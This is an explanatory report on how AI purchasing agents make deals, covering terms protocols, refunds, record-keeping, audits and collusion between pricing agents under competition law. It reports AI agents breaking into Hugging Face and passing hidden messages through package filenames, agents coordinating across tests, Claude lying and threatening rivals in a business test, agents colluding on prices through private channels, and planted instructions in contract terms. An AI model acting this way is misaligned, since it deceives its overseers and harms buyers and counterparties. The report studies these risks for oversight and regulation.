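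In a pre-launch version of the Legal Context Protocol, a supplier puts a small file at a standard location on its website. The file points to a separate document containing the terms and can include a hash of that document. Before placing an order, the buyer's agent fetches the file and saves the hash with the order. If the supplier later adds a 10% limit to the terms, the new document's hash will not match the saved one.

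The protocol has four levels:

- At the first, the agent can find the terms, and going ahead with the deal counts as accepting them.
- The second adds the hash, which proves what the terms were.
- The third adds a digital signature that ties a particular party to particular terms.
- The fourth connects the deal to services such as escrow or dispute resolution.

The first level is legally the weakest. American courts have often refused to enforce website terms that a user had no clear notice of, and a company could argue that its agent never opened the file. A judge will decide whether this was consent, whatever the protocol's developers call it. A signature is better evidence of consent, though it does not show that the agent interpreted the terms correctly or that its principal would have accepted them.

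The protocol also doesn't resolve conflicts between two sets of terms. The manufacturer may publish its own terms, which make suppliers pay in full for late delivery. Both hashes could be valid, and a court would still have to decide which document governs the order. The protocol also allows terms in any format, including plain text, so a dishonest seller could plant instructions in them for the buyer's agent, which is supposed to read them carefully.

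Valid cryptographic proof of a transaction does not show that the parties fulfilled the contract. The manufacturer's order could have valid signatures while the parts are still in the supplier's warehouse. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) bases a proposed dispute procedure for agents on this distinction. It is an Internet-Draft by one author at the company SwarmSync.AI.

The Legal Context Protocol has more support, but it is unclear how widely it is used. Its 17 founding contributors include Google, IBM and Wayfair, and more than half are from the blockchain industry, although the protocol does not require a blockchain. Companies can already use the specification and sample code for free. The American Arbitration Association says the protocol is designed to move to a neutral foundation. The association's announcement does not report how many websites publish the file or whether anyone has used it in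 a dispute.

The American Arbitration Association has an interest in the protocol's success, since deals that name a dispute service could bring it more cases, but its concern is still reasonable. The association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* argues that existing legal systems depend on knowing who took part in a deal, what they intended and whom to hold accountable. Its *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* (2026) warns against leaving lawsuits and regulators to shape the rules after things go wrong. Competing dispute services would find the protocol easier to trust if control of it moved to a foundation.

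### Refunds, damages and arbitration

For consumers, the simplest remedy may come from ordinary consumer law rather than rules about AI. In the EU, someone who buys goods online can generally withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. Since June 2026, traders that sell through a website or app have also had to provide an online withdrawal function. A shopper whose agent bought a second snowboard could return it without proving that the agent had made a mistake.

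This right has exceptions, including custom-made goods and hotel bookings for specific dates. The Santa Cruz trip would not normally qualify. American shoppers have no general right to cancel an online purchase, so they depend more on the shop's return policy or their card issuer.

The component manufacturer is a business, so it does not have the EU right. It can claim damages for late delivery, subject to any valid limit in the contract, but it must prove its losses. It may also be able to reject the parts, depending on the governing law and how important the delivery date was. But if its own agent had accepted the later date, the supplier would not be in breach.

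The manufacturer might then seek compensation from the agent's provider. The UN's Model Law does not rule out such claims, but software contracts often limit them, sometimes to the fees the customer has paid. A provider that charged $500 for the year might owe at most $500 for a $30,000 loss. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, cover software but not purely financial losses.

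If the companies cannot settle, they can agree to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker gives a binding ruling. This can suit international orders because most countries have joined a 1958 convention under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. But arbitration depends on consent, so the supplier must show that the manufacturer agreed to it. If an agent accepted the arbitration clause without any person noticing, the same questions about attribution and evidence come up.

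The cost of resolving a dispute also has to be proportionate to the amount at stake. Two companies might pay for a full hearing over $30,000, but a shopper wouldn't over $40 headphones. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the AAA is promoting AI tools that analyse documents and draft proposed settlements, while human arbitrators make the final decisions. Such tools could make smaller claims affordable. Shops would probably save everyone money by simply refunding claims below a certain amount.

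## Records and external review

An arbitrator or a refund desk can judge a deal between two agents only from the records the agents left. In the dispute over late parts, the manufacturer needs proof that the supplier's agent promised delivery by 2 November. A reviewer judging whether the manufacturer's own agent negotiated well needs much more, including the offers that agent turned down.

### What the record should contain

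| Entry | Who has it | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and offers, with times | Both companies | Who promised what, and when it became binding |
| The mandate in force at each offer | The agent's principal | Whether the agent stayed within its limits |
| Model version, settings and instructions | The principal or the agent's provider | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
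| Rejected offers and the agent's private notes | The principal | Whether a better deal was available |
| Approvals, with times and what the approver saw | The principal | Whether someone approved the real terms before the agent committed |

Because mandates change, records need to include each version of the mandate, when it took effect and when each deal was made. If the manufacturer cut its limit from $100 to $90 at noon on Wednesday, a deal at $95 was within the mandate at 11:55 but a breach at 12:05. A file that holds only the latest mandate would make both look like breaches.

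Signatures and hashes can stop either company from secretly rewriting the shared part of the record. Each message carries a number, the time, a hash of the previous message and the sender's signature. If the supplier later changes "delivery by 2 November" to "20 November" in its copy, the altered message no longer matches the hash in the buyer's signed reply. The numbers show whether a message is missing, and a signed receipt stops the recipient from claiming that a message never arrived.

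The private part of the record is harder to protect, since the manufacturer could write an approval on Friday and date it Tuesday. To prevent this, its system could send a hash of each private entry to an outside timestamping service as soon as it creates the entry. If the system adds random text to the entry before hashing it, the service can't work out the contents from the hash. A timestamp shows that the entry existed on Tuesday, but not that it was true or complete.

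### Who should hold it

A single archive of complete records would be convenient for reviewers, but it would attract thieves because it would contain both sides' price limits. It seems safer for each company to keep its own records and for an independent custodian to keep only their hashes. A company could still delete an embarrassing file, but the hash would show that the file had existed. The companies' contract could let an arbitrator assume that a file missing from a company's records would have hurt that company's case.

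This arrangement works less well when one provider runs both agents, as Meta would in a sale between two Muse users. The provider would control both sets of private records and might itself be the party under review. Each user should therefore be able to export a complete copy, or an outside custodian should hold an encrypted one.

A reviewer can see trade secrets without publishing them. For example, the manufacturer could let the reviewer examine its mandate in a secure system that blocks copying. The reviewer could then report that the agent had stayed within its limit without stating the limit.

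### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Under Articles 19 and 26, the developer and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. A regulator can demand the developer's logs if it gives reasons, but it must protect any trade secrets in them.

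These duties begin in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Like the Act's rules on human oversight, they probably would not cover the component buyer's agent.

Even for high-risk systems, the Act does not require a negotiation log to include rejected offers, the mandate, or signatures that the other side can check. It lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification. Six months is also a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a commercial dispute. In England, a company generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, so the two companies would do better to agree on a longer period.

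### Sampling deals

A retailer whose agents make 10,000 deals a day can ask a reviewer to examine a random sample. If a share *p* of all deals are in breach, the chance that a sample of *n* deals includes at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if 1% of all deals are in breach, a sample of 299 has just over a 95% chance of including at least one.

| Share of deals in breach | Deals needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
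|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the reviewer finds no breaches in 299 deals, the retailer can be fairly confident that the true breach rate is below 1%, which could still mean almost 100 bad deals a day. If the reviewer finds three, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 2.9%, so a sample of this size is better for detecting a problem than for measuring how bad it is.

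Much smaller samples would have revealed breaches by the agents in Liu's tests. The share of agreements with a breach ranged from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. Checking 16 agreements would give a 95% chance of finding at least one breach by even the best model.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every breach in the sample. A reviewer who misses half of them needs 598 deals instead of 299. Software can help with the simpler checks. Liu's program flagged a leaked limit when the figure appeared in the same sentence as wording such as "the lowest we can accept", unless the agent was only repeating the other side's offer. These rules needed correcting after early tests produced false alarms. They might also miss an agent that wrote "my boss gets nervous around a hundred".

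The retailer shouldn't choose the sample, and it should seal the records before it learns which negotiations the reviewer will pick. The list the reviewer picks from also has to include talks that failed, because an agent can leak a secret or wrongly reject a good offer without making a deal.

If one deal in 10,000 would ruin the company, a random sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including it, so the retailer should have someone review every very large deal and sample the rest. A reviewer who reads deals one at a time will miss patterns across them, such as a purchase that an agent split into several orders to avoid approval.

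### Running the negotiation again

Sampling can find an agent that broke a rule, but the manufacturer may want to know why its agent accepted $97 when no rule forbade it. The reviewer can investigate this with a replay, which means restoring the agent's instructions, mandate and information, changing one thing, and running the negotiation again. The change might be a different model, a new instruction or the removal of one sentence from the supplier's message. Anthropic did this on a larger scale when it re-ran the trading floors in Project Swap.

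One replay proves little because a language model's answers vary, so the reviewer has to run both versions many times and compare the averages. Suppose the agent buys from the $97 supplier in 41 of 50 runs when that supplier pays its provider a commission, and in 9 of 50 when it doesn't. That would be strong evidence of steering. Smaller effects take more runs to detect. If the agreed price typically varies by about $3 between runs, the reviewer needs roughly 140 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a $1 difference.

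The main difficulty is that the supplier's recorded replies no longer fit once the manufacturer's agent sends a different message, so somebody has to simulate the supplier. Liu avoided this problem by using a scripted counterparty, which made it possible to calculate the exact cost of a leaked limit for a rule-based agent, but only to estimate it for language models. Liu's software also checked that an agent's starting instructions were identical, byte for byte, when only the counterparty's tactics were supposed to change.

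A real supplier doesn't follow a script, so a simulated one might accept $91 when the real one would have walked away. A more modest replay tests only the agent's next message. The reviewer gives it the real conversation up to the supplier's offer of $97, with and without the suspicious sentence, and checks how often the agent accepts. This shows whether the sentence affected the agent's answer, but not what price the talks would have reached.

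Replay also requires access to the same model version. If the provider has retired it, the reviewer can test only its replacement. A dishonest provider might build an agent that behaves better when it detects a test.

### The regret test

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) raise similar objections to testing the programs that set sellers' prices. They argue that simulated tests can cover only a tiny share of the situations a program will face, and they cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that a product can hide bad behaviour from testers. Reading the code is expensive, could expose trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network. They propose examining the prices a seller charged and how much it sold.

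A seller that colludes to keep prices high gives up profit it could earn by undercutting its rivals. The regret test checks for this lost profit. For each round of sales, it requires the price charged, the quantity sold, and the probability the seller's pricing program had assigned to each possible price. It does not require the program's code or any data from rivals.

Suppose a component supplier has a cost of $80 a unit and charges $97 in 90% of rounds and $91 in the rest. It sells a unit in 40% of the rounds at $97 and would sell one in 80% at $91. Its average profit per round is 0.4 × $17 = $6.80 at the higher price and 0.8 × $11 = $8.80 at the lower one. It therefore gives up an average of $2 each time it charges $97. Because it does this in 90% of rounds, its regret is $1.80 a round.

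In general, for a cost *c*, the regret from charging *p* when *q* would have been better is the average over all rounds of

π(*p*) × [(*q* − *c*) × *x*(*q*) − (*p* − *c*) × *x*(*p*)]

where π(*p*) is the probability of charging *p* and *x* is the quantity sold at each price. The test finds the best alternative *q* for each price *p* and adds up the results. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, carry it out in four steps:

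1. Estimate what would have sold at prices the seller did not charge in each round. If the program charges $91 one time in ten, each sale at $91 counts ten times, to stand in for the other nine rounds. If it never charges a price, the test assumes that price would have sold as much as the next lower price the program does use. If there is no lower price, the test assumes the largest possible sales.
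2. Use these estimates to calculate the seller's regret.
3. Repeat the calculation for every cost the regulator considers plausible, and keep the lowest result.
4. Add a margin for error, which is larger when the data are thin. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target set by the regulator.

The first step assumes the worst about missing information, so a seller cannot pass by never trying lower prices. The original test could not handle missing prices, so it required the program to try every price occasionally, which would have excluded a shop that charges $2.99 but never $3.00.

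The test checks each price separately because a good average can hide a price that the seller could profitably change. In an example from the 2024 paper, one seller can recognise customers with little to spend. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, in line with its rival. It would pass a simpler test, because no single price for all customers would earn it more. But it could earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it charges 0.66, and the regret test detects this.

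### How a seller can pass with high prices

The third step uses the plausible cost most favorable to the seller. In the component example, suppose the regulator thinks the supplier's cost is between $75 and $90. If the cost were $85, the supplier would earn 0.4 × $12 = $4.80 a round at $97 and 0.8 × $6 = $4.80 at $91. Its regret would be zero and its prices would look perfectly competitive, even though its true cost is $80.

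Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation for the 2025 paper. Two sellers used a simple learning program for a million rounds in each of 100 runs. They usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a regret limit of 0.006, the seller would have failed if the regulator had known its cost, but passed if the regulator thought 0.3 was plausible.

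A regulator could reduce this problem by examining the seller's accounts. Hartline and colleagues also suggest making pricing programs record the costs that sellers enter. A seller could still enter a false cost, but it would then have to explain why that cost differed from the one in its accounts.

The amount of data is another obstacle. Their formula for a sufficient number of rounds is

2 × ln(2*k*²/α) × (*kP*/*r*)² × (1/π + 1)²

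Here *k* is the number of possible prices, *P* the highest price, *r* the regulator's target, α the accepted chance of a wrong result, and π the lowest probability of any price the program uses. With ten prices, each used at least 5% of the time, a target of 5% of the highest price and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 293 million rounds. A supplier that quotes 50 prices a day would need about 16,000 years to produce that many. This amount of data guarantees a reliable answer, and less may be enough in practice. Even so, the test is better suited to busy online markets than to component suppliers.

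The test can also fail an innocent seller. A small shop that prices everything at 30% above cost may be passing up profit without colluding with anyone. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because companies buy pricing programs to increase their profits, and plenty of programs do this well. This is reasonable for a large online retailer, but less so for a shop that uses software only to save time. A seller whose costs change often could also have trouble passing, since the test assumes that costs stay fixed.

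Neither paper applies the test to bargaining. A negotiated price depends on everything the two agents have said and on terms such as delivery, so there may be few comparable rounds. A language model that offers $97 doesn't normally record how likely it was to offer $91 instead. The researchers show that frequencies from recent prices can stand in for the missing probabilities if the pricing program changes slowly, but a negotiating agent may change its approach with every counterparty.

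### What a transcript can leave out

A complete set of the messages between two agents can omit how they coordinated. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how they used filenames in a software package manager as a hidden message board. The UK's AI Security Institute found instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across supposedly separate tests through public code repositories. A reviewer who read only the official messages would have missed both. The record therefore needs to include the files, websites and tools an agent used during a negotiation.

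A readable transcript may also fail to explain an agent's choice, as the contradictory notes in Erdogan and colleagues' tests showed. The manufacturer's agent might write that it chose the $97 supplier "for reliable delivery". If it switches to the $91 supplier whenever the reviewer replays the decision without the commission, the replay is better evidence of the cause than the agent's explanation.

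Messages may become harder to read as developers train agents to work in groups. Anderson warns that limits on message length during training could push agents towards shorthand that people do not understand. Using another AI model to punish bad behaviour could also teach agents to hide it. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family, since copies of one model may fail in the same way. Similarly, an AI reviewer might not flag a note such as "accept quickly, probably a typo" if it is a copy of the model that wrote it.

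Within these limits, a reviewer can establish from the record that an agent accepted $97 after seeing an offer of $91, and from replays that the commission made this more likely. To establish that someone at the provider intended it, an investigator would also need the provider's emails and design documents.

### Who would carry out the reviews

The Cooperative AI Foundation's memo with the Brookings Institution sets out five areas for action:

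- **Identify:** agent IDs and registries of models, so that people can trace an action to whoever is responsible.
- **Evaluate:** tests of how agents behave together, including whether they collude or manipulate one another.
- **Monitor:** continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works as fast as the agents do.
- **Report:** ways to report incidents before they spread.
- **Incentivise:** liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards that reward good behaviour.

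The memo's main contribution is to treat interactions between agents as something to review in their own right. It has no legal force, but insurers could give it some practical effect by requiring signed logs and regular sampling as a condition of covering losses from an agent's deals.

California has gone further with two laws, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency must publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). These organisations would assess the risks of AI systems and models. The agency must consider their expertise, their independence and how they manage conflicts of interest, and must have procedures for suspending or removing those that fall short.

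Sen. Jerry McNerney's law on assessing AI safety risks does not require any company to hire an auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from his office, calls the framework voluntary. Companies do have some reason to take part, because a court can consider an audit as evidence, though not as decisive, if someone sues over harm caused by a company's AI.

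From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will bar anyone from selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. If no state law requires controls for purchasing agents, someone who reviews their deals may not need to register.

A registered auditor's report must state what the auditor could not examine and any important gaps in the evidence. For a negotiation, this could include missing private notes or a model version that the provider had already retired. The auditor must keep the report and the evidence behind it for at least ten years, compared with six months in the EU's AI Act. The law requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company, but the auditor need not give it to anyone else. To be sure of seeing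 an audit of the manufacturer's agent, the supplier would have to ask for it in its contract with the manufacturer.

Companies can also follow voluntary standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A certificate shows that an auditor has checked the organisation's processes, but not how its agent behaves when a supplier's agent gives it false information.

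MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects the California laws to lead to audit requirements and calls 2027 "the year of the AI audit".

### Single systems or interactions?

Both California laws refer to "an AI system or model", which may cover several agents that one company runs together. Nothing prevents an auditor from testing those agents against other companies' agents, but neither law requires such a test or gives the auditor access to those companies' records. An auditor working for the manufacturer could confirm that its agent stayed within its mandate in every deal and never see that ten suppliers all refused to go below $97.

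Developers' own tests have a similar gap. Anderson found only two multi-agent tests in the system cards that AI companies publish with new models. One was a basic set of capability tests for Claude Opus 5. The other was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. Claude lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in that test after Anthropic had trained it to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed this training and some business training from a later model. A test of one agent answering questions would probably not have revealed the behaviour.

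Checking agents one by one can also miss harm they cause together. Anderson cites a hacking group that divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to different copies of Claude. In purchasing, one agent might ask for a supplier's stock levels, another for its delivery dates and a third for its payment terms. Although each question is ordinary, the answers together could reveal that the supplier is desperate for cash.

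Anyone reviewing interactions would need the shared records from both sides and at least some of each side's private records. Two companies could name in their contract a reviewer who may open both sides' records after a complaint. For a whole market, a regulator or the marketplace would have to collect the records, since no single buyer or seller has them all.

### Cost and independence

Serious investigations are expensive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided the credits for free. METR also used a model from the same family as the agents that carried out the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong, but an investigator that can't afford to work without the company's help is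 in a weak position if the company dislikes its questions.

The California laws address some obvious conflicts of interest. Under SB 813, the company under review may pay a verification organisation at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own work, seeking a job with the audited company during the audit, or assigning anyone who worked on the audited system for that company in the previous 12 months. It also protects auditors' employees from retaliation if they report misconduct to the state.

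These rules still let a company choose its auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Plants* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

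The incentives are much the same for purchasing agents as for factories in Gujarat, though the settings are very different. A marketplace could charge ten cents on each deal, put the money in a separate fund and let an outside body assign reviewers at random. At 10,000 deals a day, the fund would collect $1,000. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour and spends ten minutes on each deal, a sample of 299 deals would cost about $5,000, so the fund could pay for one such sample every five days.

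## Collusion between agents and the law on pricing algorithms

A reviewer who sampled deals across a marketplace might notice that ten component suppliers' agents all refuse to go below $97. The suppliers' managers may have agreed on that price themselves, or their agents may have agreed on it by message. Or there may have been no agreement, and each agent learned separately that when it cut its price, the others cut theirs too. Competition law treats these three cases very differently, even though buyers pay $97 in each.

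### Why two sellers might hold back

Suppose two sellers make the same product at a cost of $10 a unit. In each round, both decide how much to produce, and the price is $100 minus $1 for each unit they produce in total. Economists call this a Cournot market.

| | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 30 | 30 | $40 | $900 | $900 |
| Both collude | 22.5 | 22.5 | $55 | $1,012.50 | $1,012.50 |
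| A cheats | 33.75 | 22.5 | $43.75 | $1,139.06 | $759.38 |

When the two companies compete, each produces the amount that earns it the most given the other's output. When they collude, they produce what a single owner of both companies would choose. Colluding earns them a combined $225 more a round, but buyers lose $787.50, because they pay $15 more for each of 45 units and go without 15 others that were worth more than $40 to them.

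Collusion is fragile because each seller can earn more by cheating. If B keeps its output at 22.5 units, A can raise its own to 33.75 and earn an extra $126.56. In a market that lasted one round, both sellers would see this and the collusion would fail.

Repeated rounds change the calculation. Suppose each seller produces 22.5 units until the other produces more, and then goes back to 30 for good. A cheat gains $126.56 once and loses $112.50 in every later round. One round of punishment would not be enough to deter A, but two would, unless A cared little about future profits. If A values a dollar in the next round at δ dollars today, collusion lasts when

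1,012.50/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,139.06 + 900δ/(1 − δ)

This works out as δ ≥ 9/17, or about 0.53. When software updates prices every few minutes, the next round's profit is worth almost as much as the same profit now, so δ is close to 1 and easily meets this condition.

To collude, each seller only needs to see what the other did and expect a reaction, so they don't have to exchange messages. Collusion gets harder with more sellers, because each has a smaller share of the collusive profit to protect. With ten sellers in the same market, a seller that cheats gains $410 at once and loses about $136 in each later round, so the punishment has to last four rounds instead of two. Collusion is also harder when sellers negotiate in private, because they can't punish a discount they don't know about. Denmark removed that obstacle when it published individual prices for concrete.

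### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

The best-known early experiment is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). It tested Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different prices, keeps a score for each price in each situation, and updates the scores as profits come in. Two such programs, competing to sell similar products, learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several rounds before gradually returning to the old level.

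This showed that software could learn to punish by itself, but it did not persuade everyone that businesses would see the same behavior. The programs needed long and costly training, and a rival who understood them could easily exploit them.

Language models avoid the training problem because they can already follow a business instruction. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market. Each agent set one firm's price for 300 rounds. It saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could not message each other, and their instructions did not reveal that the rival was also software.

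With a cost of $1 a unit, the competitive price in this market is about $1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge about $1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. In both sets, they told the agent to maximise long-run profit. In the first they added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability", and in the second that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets, but the first led to much higher prices and to total profits close to what a single owner would earn.

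A manager could write either instruction in good faith, and a lawyer would probably not object to the first. That makes it hard to regulate collusion by checking what companies tell their agents.

The researchers then looked for a reason in the agents' notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences (under 0.3%) mentioned a price war, and most of those were about avoiding one. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers went back to early rounds of the same games, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose its price again. The agent then set a substantially higher price. So the concern helped cause the high prices, even though a monitor searching the notes for the phrase would rarely have found it.

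Fish and colleagues report similar results with GPT-4, now an old model, and GPT-5.2, which reasons much better. The results also held when demand changed randomly and when different pricing programs were paired.

### What agents do with a private channel

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a pricing game in which between three and eight agents sold goods and could talk to each other. Each agent paid the same wholesale price of 10, and its task was to maximise its own profit.

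When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By the third round, they had agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

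The result without the private channel is harder to interpret than the one with it, where the agents wrote down what they were doing. Two petrol stations across the road from each other often charge the same price because they compete, and identical prices close to 10 would have been good for buyers. Anthropic does not report how far above 10 the prices were, how many times it ran the game or which models it used.

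Anthropic thinks similarity is part of the explanation, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. But similar agents don't always cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which left them all worse off.

### A written ban compared with enforced rules

One remedy for agents that collude without instructions is to instruct them not to. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared that remedy with rules backed by penalties. In its Cournot market, two firms each made two products and could collude by taking one product each.

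The researchers tested six pairings of firms using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both firms used the same model in three pairings and different models in the other three. Each pairing played 15 times under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition. The first condition had no rules. In the second, the agents' prompts included a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market.

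In the third, a program monitored both firms' output and market shares for signs of collusion. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend a firm from the market. Both agents saw the current status of the rules in every round, and a firm could return to good standing by changing its behaviour.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
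| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a score of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with a score of 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference. GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more with the ban, scoring 3.60 compared with 2.93 without it. The enforced rules lowered the score in all six pairings. Firms with different models colluded about as much as firms with the same one, so using a variety of models does not reliably prevent collusion.

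For a penalty to deter collusion, its cost multiplied by the chance of being caught has to be at least as large as the gain from colluding. In the two-seller example, collusion adds $112.50 a round to each seller's profit. If a marketplace catches collusion half the time, the penalty has to cost the seller at least $225 for each round.

But the threat alone was not enough. The program took action in all but nine of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. A real marketplace that policed its sellers this heavily would need an appeals process, because some fines would fall on innocent firms.

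The collusion score is also weak because it measures how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market became, which are among the signs the program used to decide whom to fine. Agents may have learned to avoid those signs without competing harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds invite such gaming.

A divided market doesn't necessarily have high prices, either. The study copied its market from an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which agents often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Each product's price is $100 minus half its total output, so an output of 85 gives a price of $57.50, below the competitive price of about $63. Buyers would have depended on one firm for nearly all of each product, but they would have paid less than in a competitive market. The study is therefore much better evidence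 that agents respond to penalties than that the penalties saved buyers money.

### Would this happen in a real market?

Abada and Lambin (2023) argue that some of the high prices in these experiments may come from poor exploration rather than collusion. A program that has rarely tried low prices has too little data to estimate how much it could earn by undercutting its rival. Better software would fix poor exploration and make prices fall, but it might make real collusion more effective.

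One way to tell collusion from mistaken overpricing is to check whether a program punishes a rival's price cut. Calvano and colleagues' programs did, and Fish and colleagues found a similar pattern in their agents' prices. But GPT-4 sometimes charged more than a single owner of both firms would have, which costs both sellers money and so looks more like a mistake than coordination.

Collusion is also easier in laboratory markets than in most real ones. Laboratory markets usually have two sellers with stable costs, no new competitors and no buyers who bargain. The component manufacturer could break up a group of colluding suppliers by offering one of them a large, secret order, since a big enough order would earn that supplier more than it would lose when the others retaliated. A buyer that chose suppliers through frequent small orders at published prices would lose that advantage.

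Evidence from outside the laboratory is limited. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that profit margins at German petrol stations with nearby competitors rose after the stations adopted pricing software. Where there were only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices. Fish and colleagues also cite a finding that companies using AI pricing increased their markups faster than others, but this could be because the software was better at finding what customers would pay.

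The petrol study suggests that the risk of collusion exists outside the laboratory, at least in markets with few sellers and visible prices. None of this evidence shows how often agents that negotiate privately would collude.

### Agreement or parallel conduct

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Two sellers who agree to charge $55 break the law, but sellers who reach the same price by watching each other and separately deciding not to undercut generally do not. Economists call the second case tacit collusion. Courts allow it partly because they would struggle to order anything better, since a seller can't ignore its rival's prices and a judge is badly placed to tell it what to charge.

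This distinction works reasonably well for people, because they usually have to talk to coordinate, and talking leaves evidence. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* describes a British case from 2016 in which two sellers of celebrity posters agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and set their pricing software to undercut everyone else. When the software malfunctioned, employees complained to each other by email, and their messages made the agreement obvious.

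Agents can arrive at the same price without communicating, as they did in the experiments by Calvano and colleagues and by Fish and colleagues. This harms buyers even though there is no agreement. Agents can also discuss prices explicitly without anyone at either company knowing, as Anthropic's agents did. The result is an agreement that perhaps no person made.

Daniel Glad, a senior US Justice Department official, discussed the second problem in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. He said that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". A manager who knows that an agent is coordinating with rivals' agents, and leaves it running, could not blame the software. Glad did not say what would happen if the manager did not know, and he stressed that he was not announcing a theory for bringing charges. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ Signals Criminal Risk for AI-Powered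 Pricing Tools* notes that courts have yet to test how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms.

| How both sellers arrive at $55 | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Their managers agree on it | Illegal | Illegal |
| Their agents agree on it in messages | Probably illegal if a manager knew, otherwise unsettled | Probably illegal, but untested |
| Both give confidential data to the same pricing software and follow its advice | Possibly illegal, if each knew that the other was doing so | Possibly illegal because of the exchange of data alone |
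| Each agent learns it from public prices | Generally legal | Generally legal |

Legislators could close the gap in the last row by banning high prices that result from tacit collusion, whatever the cause. Regulators would then need to recognise such prices, and the regret test needs more data than sellers such as the component suppliers would produce. It seems more practical to prohibit specific things that make collusion easier, such as private channels between competitors' agents. Most of the recent cases and laws target another of these, software that pools competitors' data.

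### RealPage and the casino hotels

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department accused it of basing these recommendations on confidential data from competing landlords, and settled the case in November 2025. According to Glad, the settlement allows RealPage to use only rental data that are at least 12 months old and bars it from reporting rents for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the government's case against landlords.

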